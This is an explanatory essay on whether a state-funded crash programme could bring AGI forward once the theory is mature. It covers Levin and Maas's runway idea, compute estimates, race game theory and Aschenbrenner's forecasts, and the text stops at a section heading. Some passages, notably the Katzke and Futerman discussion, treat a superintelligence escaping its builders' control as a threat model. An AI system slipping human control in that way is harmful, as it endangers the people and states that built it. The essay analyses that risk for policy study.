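# Could a Manhattan Project-style effort sharply shorten the path to AGI once the research problem is well theorised?

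## The question and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as capable as humans in every cognitive domain. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas asked how anyone could tell when AGI was close enough for a government to reach it through heavy spending, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. They argued that research may reach a stage, which they call the runway, when scientists have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and can state the remaining problems clearly. From then on, a massively funded engineering project could greatly shorten the time needed to build AGI.

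The claim concerns what money could do once the theory is mature, and leaves open whether that has happened. Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that it probably had not, and they allowed that the runway might never appear, since one last discovery could turn existing hardware and software into AGI almost at once. People can therefore accept the claim whether they believe that AGI still needs ideas nobody has had or that the last necessary idea came years ago. A state project could disappoint because the theory is not ready. Even if the theory is ready, the extra money may save little time, because some steps cannot be hurried or because companies already spend enough.

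The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. President Roosevelt gave it secret, tentative approval in January 1942. The Army Corps of Engineers managed the project, which designed the bombs at Los Alamos, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and produced plutonium at Hanford. It tested the first bomb in July 1945. According to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), the project had cost about $2.2 billion by 1946, against an early estimate of $148 million, and took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

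That percentage is now the usual basis for estimating the size of an AI equivalent. Levin and Maas calculated that it came to about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy, and Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated about $122 billion for 2025. People in government have also made the comparison. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Three months later the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the current AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

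### AGI and crash programmes

The word "every" makes the definition of AGI demanding. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises an international scientific assessment which found that general-purpose systems could excel at complex work and still fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. Such a system is not AGI, even if it is very good at mathematics. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reported a trial of six models on real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

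A looser definition of AGI gives it an earlier date even if the technology is the same, so forecasts and claims of success mean little unless the reader knows which definition they use. Superintelligence is AI that goes further and greatly surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. Levin and Maas expect the gap between AGI and superintelligence to be narrow in some respects, since a machine with human-level understanding would also have a computer's speed and memory.

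On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal documents now use "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so a federal "super intelligence" programme may have nothing to do with superintelligence, or even with AGI.

A crash programme is a project that spends far more than is efficient in order to finish sooner. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out why speed costs extra when nobody knows which approach will succeed. Suppose there are ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success, and each takes a year and costs the same. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A team that tries them one after another can stop at the first success, so by Scherer's formulas it will try about 4.5 approaches on average,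 taking a year and paying the same amount for each. A team that runs all ten at once finishes in one year but pays for all ten, which more than doubles the expected cost and saves about three and a half years on average.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of an early result. In a war, an early result may well justify the extra cost, so "more than is efficient" does not mean the spending is foolish. But the calculation assumes, as Scherer states at the outset, that the team can identify many potential approaches before it starts. A team with no candidates has nothing to run in parallel, whatever its budget. This is a smaller version of the condition that Levin and Maas attach to AGI.

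Project managers know a second limit, the critical path. This is the chain of dependent tasks that sets a project's earliest possible finish. As PMI's *Crash with confidence* explains, extra staff and equipment bring the finish forward only if they shorten that chain. Speeding up any other task raises the cost without changing the finish date.

### How developers make AI systems, and how they count computing power

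The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train a network by giving it examples, typically passages of text, and having it predict each next fragment. A program measures the error of each prediction and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After a great many of these corrections, the network can write fluent text and computer code and answer questions. Developers then refine it, for example by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. This stage is called post-training, and the assessment that heise online describes found that gains in capability increasingly come from it.

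Inside Privacy's summary of the same assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, attributes progress to more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. "Algorithms" here covers the design of the network and the procedure for training it. A better algorithm reaches the same level of ability with fewer calculations, so it can reduce the need for hardware. Money buys chips quite directly and data less directly. Its effect on new algorithms is the least predictable, because those depend on researchers having ideas and testing them.

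The unit for computing power is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: a single arithmetical step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps that go into training a model. Engineers rate chips by speed, in FLOP per second, and the total follows from a short formula:

training compute = hardware speed (FLOP per second) × seconds of running × utilisation

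Utilisation is the share of rated speed that hardware achieves in practice. Berg and Ho assume it is 40%, and put the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, at about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar of its price. A billion dollars' worth of these chips therefore has a rated speed of 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between three and four times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that Berg and Ho give for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

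Each step up in the exponents below means ten times as much compute. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy. Berg and Ho discuss a national project with a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training run.

Training compute measures an input, so two models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal in ability if one team had better data or methods. It also leaves out the computing used to run finished models, which takes up a share of the chips that companies buy.

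### Sooner than what?

A state project shortens the path to AGI only if AGI arrives earlier than it would have without the project. This is easy to forget because people can see how long the project took, but not when AGI would otherwise have arrived. A government programme that started in 2027 and reached AGI in 2031 would have taken four years, but it would have saved only one year if companies would have reached AGI in 2032 anyway.

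Epoch AI's work on computing power provides an example of such a comparison. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* judged that training runs of around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030 without any national project. Berg and Ho then estimated that an American project could manage a run of that size by the end of 2027, which they called about two years ahead of schedule. The difference between the two dates is a gain in computing power. It would bring AGI forward by two years only if a lack of computing power were what was delaying AGI.

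Some of the project's inputs would have existed anyway, so only its net effect counts. Berg and Ho's project pools chips that American companies own or would buy, and they estimate that pooling alone would bring the scaling of training runs forward by about a year. Several rival efforts would otherwise have used those chips, and the work they lose has to be subtracted from that gain. Levin and Maas add that new security policies, on immigration or intellectual property for instance, could disrupt research in companies and universities.

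The baseline also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. A state project that would have been enormous compared with the AI companies of 2020 is less so by 2026, and an estimate of the time it would save becomes outdated as the companies change their plans.

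Levin and Maas offer a rough standard in a footnote for what counts as "sharply" shortening the path. A path of a decade or more would be cut to about 3.5 years, as in the Manhattan Project, or at most 8, as in the Apollo programme. These figures fit Stine's histories. The first atomic test came three and a half years after Roosevelt's tentative approval, and the Moon landing of July 1969 came eight years after Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961.

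Levin and Maas admit that the standard is vague, and it covers a wide range. If AGI were ten years away, the Manhattan pace would save six and a half years and the Apollo pace only two. The standard also assumes that AGI is many years away. If companies would reach AGI unaided in four years, a state project that took three and a half would match the Manhattan Project's speed but save only six months. It seems better to read the standard as a proportion, so that a sharp shortening means cutting the remaining time by at least a fifth, and by about two thirds at the strong end.

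### Faster, wise, or likely

Debates about an AI Manhattan Project tend to conflate whether it would be faster, whether it would be wise, and whether it will happen. Levin and Maas's conditional claim is only about speed. Berg and Ho also discuss only speed, and say they are neither recommending nor predicting a national project.

Whether a crash programme would be wise is a separate question from whether it would work, because a person can believe it would work and oppose it for exactly that reason. "AI 2040", a policy roadmap by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes how to delay superintelligence. Gibbons objects to the way nuclear analogies steer AI policy, and wants the American government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Someone could hold either position and still believe that more money could speed up the work.

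Even if a Manhattan Project-style effort could sharply shorten the path to AGI, governments would not necessarily start one. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a hundredfold increase in both spending and computing power, together with better algorithms, will be enough for AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. But it disputes that the national security state must therefore take over the research.

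Washington's initiatives so far are not Manhattan Project-style efforts to build AGI. The Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, puts over $5 billion into using AI to speed up scientific research across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump established in October 2026, coordinates strategy and has 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*).

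The three questions are related. Levin and Maas expect that a government that comes to believe there is a fast route to AGI will conclude that its rivals can take it too, and will start at once, perhaps before the science justifies it. They also warn that haste could compromise safety, and a serious accident could delay a project by as much time as it had gained.

### Four views on speed

Levin and Maas argue that money can greatly shorten the time needed to reach AGI once the theory is mature, and that the theory was most likely not mature in 2020.

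In *Situational Awareness* (2024), chapter *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the steady growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency already shows the route to AGI. He expects officials to come to support a state project as results accumulate, much as they came to support the Manhattan Project once most physicists believed a bomb was possible.

The philosopher of science Marta Halina and the historian of science Joseph Martin, whom Levin and Maas cite, think basic research on AGI is far less mature than nuclear physics was just before the Manhattan Project. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that some of the basic operations of human thought remain undiscovered. On this view, AGI research has not yet reached a stage where more money could speed it up.

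Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" takes a fourth view, that private companies are already running the sprint. Levin and Maas thought the private sector effectively could not afford to spend on that scale, which they put at $80 billion a year, but Anthropic now spends about half that on compute and infrastructure alone.

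## The argument that a mature theory opens the way to a sprint

Levin and Maas suggest that if the American government had spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, ten years before the Manhattan Project, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Officials would not have known what to spend the money on, as they did by 1942, because physicists had not yet divided the problem into separate tasks such as enriching uranium, working the metals and designing explosive lenses (charges shaped to squeeze the bomb's core evenly).

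The change in those ten years was in surface area, which is how far a research problem can be divided into parts that many people and machines can work on at once. The argument has the following steps.

1. Research problems differ in surface area.
2. Advances in theory enlarge a problem's surface area, because they show what the parts are and how they fit together.
3. While the surface area is small, extra money buys little, since each discovery has to wait for the one before it. Once it is large, money buys progress quickly.
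4. The surface area of AGI will at some point be large enough for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to finish the work within several years.
5. A government that recognises this point, and expects AGI to decide who dominates world politics, may well pay for such a project.

Once the theory is mature, a state could therefore greatly shorten the path to AGI, and it may quite suddenly have a strong reason to try.

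Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute in general terms. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Levin and Maas support with precedents. The atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project, the LIGO gravitational-wave detector and the Large Hadron Collider were all completed through large-scale engineering, and Levin and Maas see no compelling reason to expect AGI to be different.

Completed megaprojects show that engineering can solve some problems, but they are poor evidence that AGI is one of them. A problem that someone solves with a single inexpensive insight never becomes a megaproject, so a list of completed megaprojects will contain only problems that engineering could solve.

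Step 5 concerns what governments would be willing to do, and the evidence for it comes from budgets. LIGO cost less than $33 million a year, and the Human Genome Project cost the equivalent of about $400 million a year. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landing each took about 0.4% of GDP at their peak, or some $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. Levin and Maas attribute the difference to geopolitical urgency. They add that the United States expected to spend around $16 billion a year for 60 years on the F-35 fighter, which has far less military promise than AGI.

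A runway sprint is a state-backed crash programme, like the Manhattan Project, that starts once the theory is ready and aims to reach AGI within a few years. It would have very roughly 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. A government could covertly fund private companies or spread the work over many sites, rather than build a secret town like Los Alamos, because computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than experimental physics.

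The two measures of size, 0.4% of GDP and 10 to 100 times existing projects, were compatible in 2020, when OpenAI's largest backer had promised it $1 billion over several years. They no longer are, because ten times Anthropic's current spending on compute and infrastructure would be close to $400 billion a year, more than three times 0.4% of American GDP in 2025.

### Three scenarios

Levin and Maas place the surface area of AGI on a continuum. At one end is the time before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, when money was almost irrelevant because nobody had formulated the problem. At the other is a future in which scientists have answered every theoretical question and only construction remains. Levin and Maas describe three ways the field might move between those ends.

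In the scenario they considered most likely in 2020, Marcus is right that basic ideas are missing, so making current systems larger will not produce AGI. Steady research over the coming decades may supply those ideas, and a sprint would then become possible.

Alternatively, the field may already be ready for a sprint, and few people have noticed. The example given was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. If GPT-3 fell short only because of its size, then adding parameters, data and computing power would lead to AGI, whether at GPT-5 or at GPT-12. There would still be difficulties, but a large number of well-paid computer scientists could confidently expect to solve them. A government that saw the chance could then get to AGI well before OpenAI.

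There may also be no runway, because one last discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, could make AGI possible with existing technology. A sprint would then be of little use, because nobody would know what to look for before the discovery and hardly anything would remain to be done after it.

The case for preferring the first scenario rests mostly on how people behaved. Almost no leading laboratory or researcher claimed to have a complete engineering plan. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each had a research budget above $10 billion and could have paid for a convincing proposal. There were also no credible rumours of a secret American or Chinese project. Levin and Maas concluded that the simplest explanation was that the surface area was still too small.

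### Six signals, and how vague they are

Since nobody can measure surface area directly, Levin and Maas suggest six kinds of evidence that it has grown enough for a sprint.

- Roadmapped sub-problems: researchers can list separate problems whose solutions would together amount to AGI, and can state the goal about as clearly as "land a man on the Moon".
- A known production function: researchers can estimate how much performance they will gain from a given amount of computing power, data or training time, so a government can divide its budget sensibly.
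- Capital intensiveness: progress depends mostly on things that money buys in any quantity, such as chips, and less on discoveries, which do not double when the number of researchers doubles.
- Parallelism: there are several promising ways round each likely obstacle, and teams can try them at the same time.
- Feedback speed: researchers learn quickly whether an approach works. If a system had to train for years in the physical world, no budget could make the project shorter than that.
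- Behaviour of key actors: a laboratory suddenly seeks vastly more funding, or a government turns nationalistic about AI research, perhaps because it knows something that outsiders do not.

They do not say how many of these criteria must be met, or what to conclude when the criteria conflict. This omission matters most for a system that only needs to be made bigger. Researchers might know fairly precisely how extra computing power would improve it, and get their results quickly, but still be unable to list the component problems of general intelligence. The field would then be unready by the first criterion, but ready according to the scenario built around GPT-3.

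In a footnote, Levin and Maas admit that the criteria are vague and argue that they have to be, because if they were fully concrete it would already be clear how close the runway was. That seems right about the list of sub-problems, which is a large part of the missing theory, but less convincing about the other criteria. An assessor could decide today that feedback counts as fast if a team can test a typical idea within a month, or that parallelism requires at least three independent approaches to each known obstacle, without knowing whether AGI research meets either standard. Levin and Maas leave it to AGI theorists, managers of past megaprojects and policymakers to sharpen the criteria together.

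No later paper seems to turn the six signals into measurements. Maas's subsequent survey, *Advanced AI Governance*, maps the problems, options and proposals of the whole field. The post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* sets out related indicators for telling a fast path to AGI from a slow one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), policymakers and experts met in the US Capitol in September 2025 to discuss, among other things, what might warn of a transition to more general and autonomous systems. Indicators like these help someone judge when AGI will arrive, but they do not settle whether money could bring the date forward, because even if AGI were two years away, it could still depend on a step that no government can speed up.

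### Why the incentives might flip

The second half of the conclusion, that states may suddenly have a strong reason to sprint, needs a separate argument. Levin and Maas thought that governments in 2020 had fairly good reasons to cooperate on AI. Cooperation brought good publicity and eased competition. A state that stopped cooperating stood to gain little in the short run beyond better tools for cyberwarfare, and AGI was a distant and uncertain prize. But they thought this restraint depended on each government continuing to conclude that no amount of money would get it to AGI.

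Once the theory is mature, a Manhattan Project-style effort could sharply shorten the path to AGI, and the fear that a rival will start first pushes each government to start immediately. Levin and Maas call the result a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected.

They give no payoffs, but a later model by researchers at the RAND Corporation makes it easy to supply some. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. It defines AGI as a system that can substitute for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance, which is slightly looser than "every cognitive domain". Exactly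 one country reaches AGI first. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to be first than the other. If either accelerates, both incur a penalty, which represents accidents, misuse, war or loss of control over the system.

Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2, that a country at the baseline pace has a 20% chance of beating a sprinting rival, and that the shared cost of a sprint is 1. If neither sprints, each can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If one sprints alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 7.4, and the other 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 2.6. If both sprint, the odds are even again but both pay the cost, which leaves 5 each. (Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.)

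| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| Country 1 sprints | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 7.4 by sprinting and 6 by holding back. If Country 2 sprints, Country 1 gets 5 by sprinting and 2.6 by holding back. Country 1 should therefore sprint in either case, and the same reasoning applies to Country 2. Both end up with 5, though they would each get 6 if both held back.

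### When both sides fear losing control

Now raise the shared cost from 1 to 4 and leave everything else as it was.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| Country 1 sprints | 4.4, −0.4 | 2, 2 |

If Country 2 sprints, Country 1 should still sprint, because it gets 2 instead of −0.4. But if Country 2 holds back, Country 1 should now hold back too, because it gets 6 instead of 4.4. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because each side wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

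The point at which one game turns into the other is easy to find. A country that sprints against a restrained rival raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%. That extra 30%, multiplied by the gap of 8 between first and second place, is worth 2.4. In general, if A is the value of being first, B the value of being second and x the slower country's chance of winning, Abraham and colleagues show that restraint is stable when

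shared cost > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and that below this level the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The structure of the race therefore depends on how governments judge its dangers, and a mature theory does not settle that.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that any government with a good reason to race to superintelligence also has a good reason to think the race very dangerous, and that the danger grows with the expected advantage. The case for racing assumes that the first state to have superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. But a system that could overwhelm any army would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. The advantage would also be decisive only if the system improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up, and such fast improvement would leave engineers little time to develop ways of controlling it.

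They also warn that rivals who believe they are about to lose everything may attack data centres or chip factories before the project is complete. This matters for speed as well as safety, since a sprint that provokes sabotage might finish later than a quieter programme. They add that success would give enormous power to the few people in charge of the system, which could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

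Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in verification rather than appeals to the common good, because verification can make holding back the less risky choice for a state. In one of their examples, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it does not. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. If inspections persuaded it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, building would become the riskier choice, even though nobody had changed their mind about how dangerous the technology was.

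The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple rule for when a state does better to pause if the other side pauses. A state that builds superintelligence while the other side pauses is sure to win the race, so it has to weigh only the value of winning, W, against the harm of a catastrophe, D, and can ignore the harm of losing. Pausing is the better reply when the probability of catastrophe is above W / (W + D). That threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

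That last result depends on what restraint means. In the post's game, if both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence. In the game of Abraham and colleagues, AGI arrives anyway, and a country that keeps to the baseline pace still has an even chance of coming second. The runway is more like the second case, because a government that declines to sprint does not stop companies at home or abroad from working towards AGI. Governments therefore still have reason to fear losing. If a sprint carried a 15% risk of catastrophe, a shared cost of 2.4 in the example would put the cost of the catastrophe itself at 16, twice the gap between first and second place. Restraint is then stable only if both governments think losing control is at least twice as bad as losing the race.

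Restraint also requires each government to know what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think this is achievable because a superintelligence project would be too large to hide and inspectors could tell it apart from most civilian work. But the sprint that Levin and Maas describe might consist of secret subsidies to companies with computing spread over many sites, which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary business. Inspection becomes harder still as AI companies' own building approaches the scale of a state project.

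A mature theory could make restraint less attractive even if governments fear catastrophe as much as before. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a choice between pausing work on superintelligence and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. One of their variables, σ, stands for technological uncertainty. They describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two sides always wins, so in practice σ measures how far luck decides the winner. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these thresholds:

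| | σ = 0.2 (more luck) | σ = 0.1 (less luck) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if the rival pauses | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Pause even if the rival races | 2.2 | 8.9 |

Each number shows how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, before a state prefers to pause. Halving the uncertainty doubles the first threshold and quadruples the second. A government that knew the production function could predict much better what its money would achieve, which would put it towards the right of the table. This supports the view that cooperation becomes harder on the runway, though gradually.

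### Why there should be a threshold

Even if surface area grows along a continuum, a field can "enter" a runway at a particular time, partly because the definition includes a fixed budget and a deadline. Suppose a Manhattan-sized project begun today would take 12 years to reach AGI, and each year of ordinary research cuts a year from that figure. The field would then enter the runway in four years if the limit is eight years, the length of the Apollo programme, or in two years if the limit is ten. The date of entry depends partly on the limit the assessor chooses, and nothing special needs to happen in the laboratory that year.

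The incentives are another matter, because a choice can flip while the facts behind it change smoothly. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version of their game with many rounds. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives. If it does not, both countries collect the ordinary returns on their AI work and play again. Suppose that each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. Restraint is then stable when

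((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, c is the shared cost, and C − F is how much more a country earns per round by keeping to the baseline pace than by accelerating alone. Take the numbers from the first table, the prisoner's dilemma. The second bracket comes to 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. If careful development earns an extra 0.1 per round, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI is below one in 15 per round, or about 6.7%. At 6% both countries can hold back. At 7% each would rather sprint.

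So a gradual rise in the odds of AGI could produce an abrupt change of policy, even without a dramatic breakthrough. The model simplifies a good deal by keeping the chance of AGI the same in every round, whereas real governments would see it rising and might move early. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that a single round between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage and that repeating the game makes the competition worse, although shared existential risks could still create conditions for cooperation.

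Levin and Maas expect the sudden flip only if the feasibility of a sprint depends on a few theoretical breakthroughs rather than on inputs that scale smoothly. But the GPT-3 scenario assumes smooth scaling. If AGI comes from ever larger models, governments may be on the runway for years and raise their spending step by step, because they wouldn't have to choose between spending nothing and spending $80 billion. This weakens the argument about incentives more than the argument about speed, which requires only that spending saves more time as the theory matures. That could happen gradually.

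### Reading other people's behaviour

The judgement that the runway still lay ahead in 2020 rested largely on what companies and governments were doing, which can be misleading evidence because they may copy one another. If one laboratory studies the problem and decides not to seek a huge budget, and nine others follow its lead, an observer may count ten independent opinions where there is only one. Copying can also mislead in the other direction. If one laboratory raises a vast sum and its competitors match it for fear of falling behind, the whole industry can appear to have discovered how to turn money into AGI.

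Government spending is least reliable as a signal during a race, which is when people most want to use it. If a government starts early because it fears a rival, its spending is better evidence of that fear than of the surface area of AGI.

They accept that all the actors might be overlooking the runway, and that any company or state may misjudge it, as they think DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did with its Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s. Their partial reply is that even if nine sprints out of ten were premature, the tenth would make the possibility worth taking seriously. They also give more weight to actors with a good record and access to private information. This is a fair reason to watch well-informed laboratories, but a laboratory with excellent information may still be copying another. The other five signals avoid this problem because they concern the research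 itself. An assessor can check how much performance a tenfold increase in computing power buys, or how long an experiment takes, without asking who else believes that AGI is close.

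## The case for a government AGI project now, and what governments have done

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, argues that a government could already follow a route to AGI. His evidence is a trend that he expects to continue until models reach AGI, and he does not list the sub-problems that remain.

### Counting orders of magnitude

The argument comes from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 series. He counts the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that separate one generation of models from the next. He estimates that the training compute of leading models grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little more than threefold. Better algorithms added about another half by cutting the calculations needed for a given ability to roughly a third each year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective compute, about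 tenfold a year.

He adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means removing whatever stops a model from using an ability it already has. For instance, a model does worse on a mathematical problem when it must answer in one go than when it can work through the steps.

By Aschenbrenner's count, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school pupil. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with 5 as his best guess. He argued that a second jump of that size could plausibly produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher. That standard is narrower than "every cognitive domain", but he thinks it is the one that matters because such models could speed up AI research.

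This argument relies on two of the six signals that Levin and Maas suggest: a known production function and progress that depends mostly on capital. Its weak point is the last step, which relies on the comparison with schoolchildren to translate a count of inputs into ability. Even if effective compute grows as Aschenbrenner expected, it will produce AGI in 2027 only if AGI requires about five orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4, and nobody has measured how much it requires.

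The count does give a simple estimate of how much time a state project could save. If effective compute grows tenfold a year anyway, a project that made the largest training run ten times bigger would reach any given level one year early. A hundredfold increase would save two years. The saving shrinks if secrecy slows the flow of ideas. Suppose a project gains its factor of ten at the start, but its security rules halve the rate of algorithmic improvement. It would then lose a quarter of an order of magnitude each year relative to the path it replaced, and its lead would be gone after four years.

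### Why he expects the state to take over

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects the government's response to AI to resemble its response to Covid in 2020. In late February of that year, few officials took Covid seriously. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. With AI, he expects years of underreaction and then a sudden, clumsy and enormous response.

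His second precedent is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the possibility early and drafted the letter that Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939. The US government formed a committee, but Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December. Szilard believed that official slowness had delayed the bomb by at least a year.

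Aschenbrenner expects three things to change minds in Washington. The first is scientists and executives seeing his extrapolations come true. The second is a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems on its own. The third, which he thinks is fairly likely to be a major factor, is the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading AI labs.

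He does not think the government needs to nationalise the companies. The relationship could resemble the one between the Pentagon and Boeing, or the government could form a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud providers. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He points out that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one.

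Aschenbrenner's dates leave little room for a state project to save time. In his scenario, the project is under way by 2027 or 2028, AI systems are rapidly automating AI research by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030. If companies are on the same trend line, a government that joins them in 2028 has perhaps a year to speed up progress before the automated research begins. He does say an earlier start would be better, but mainly because officials would need a couple of years to improve security, learn the subject and build a merged laboratory that works.

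### What the state would add

Some of what Aschenbrenner wants from the state could make AGI arrive sooner. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The project would use every available chip, build a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time and put the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions more chips. He doesn't estimate how much time this would save, or compare the project with what companies would build on their own.

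Most of the chapter concerns security and control. Aschenbrenner believes that without the government's help China could steal the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. He argues that a company probably cannot defend itself against a determined state, so the intelligence agencies would have to vet researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in sealed government facilities and limit their freedom to leave. These rules could well be necessary, but they would make it harder to recruit people and share ideas.

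Aschenbrenner also thinks that no chief executive should command a system that could overthrow a government, and he prefers the chain of command that already controls nuclear weapons. He wants the project to be far enough ahead of rivals to use some of its lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months when test results look worrying. Competing companies would find it hard to agree on such a delay. The delay would deliberately slow the state project, and Aschenbrenner would count that as a success.

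He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". It is a prediction about who will control the technology, so it could be right even if the project did not bring AGI any sooner.

### The recommendation to Congress

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put more emphasis on speed. In 2024 it recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Commission's definition of AGI also requires a system to outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.

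The Commission proposed giving the government authority to sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the Secretary of Defense give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. Manufacturers must fill DX-rated orders before others, so a data centre waiting for transformers or chips could move to the front of the queue.

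A priority rating could save time if a lack of equipment is delaying the work. But it only changes who gets the existing supply, so any delay to other developers reduces the net gain. The Commission also framed its goal as a race with China, and a programme can beat China without reaching AGI any sooner than American companies would have.

The proposal has since become less prominent. In 2025, the first of the Commission's ten priority recommendations was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI production, from chips to models, and another on China's use of data. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the report's 30 recommendations, and the AI proposals it describes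 are defensive. The Commission wants independent security assessments before anyone uses Chinese models in critical infrastructure. It also wants exporters of advanced chips to prove that their sales to China do not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

Radio Free Asia's summary of the Commission's proposals does not include an AGI project, which led the list in 2024. The summary is selective, so the Commission may have mentioned the project briefly elsewhere, but it is no longer one of the Commission's main requests. There is no sign that the Commission publicly rejected it.

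### A project to prevent theft

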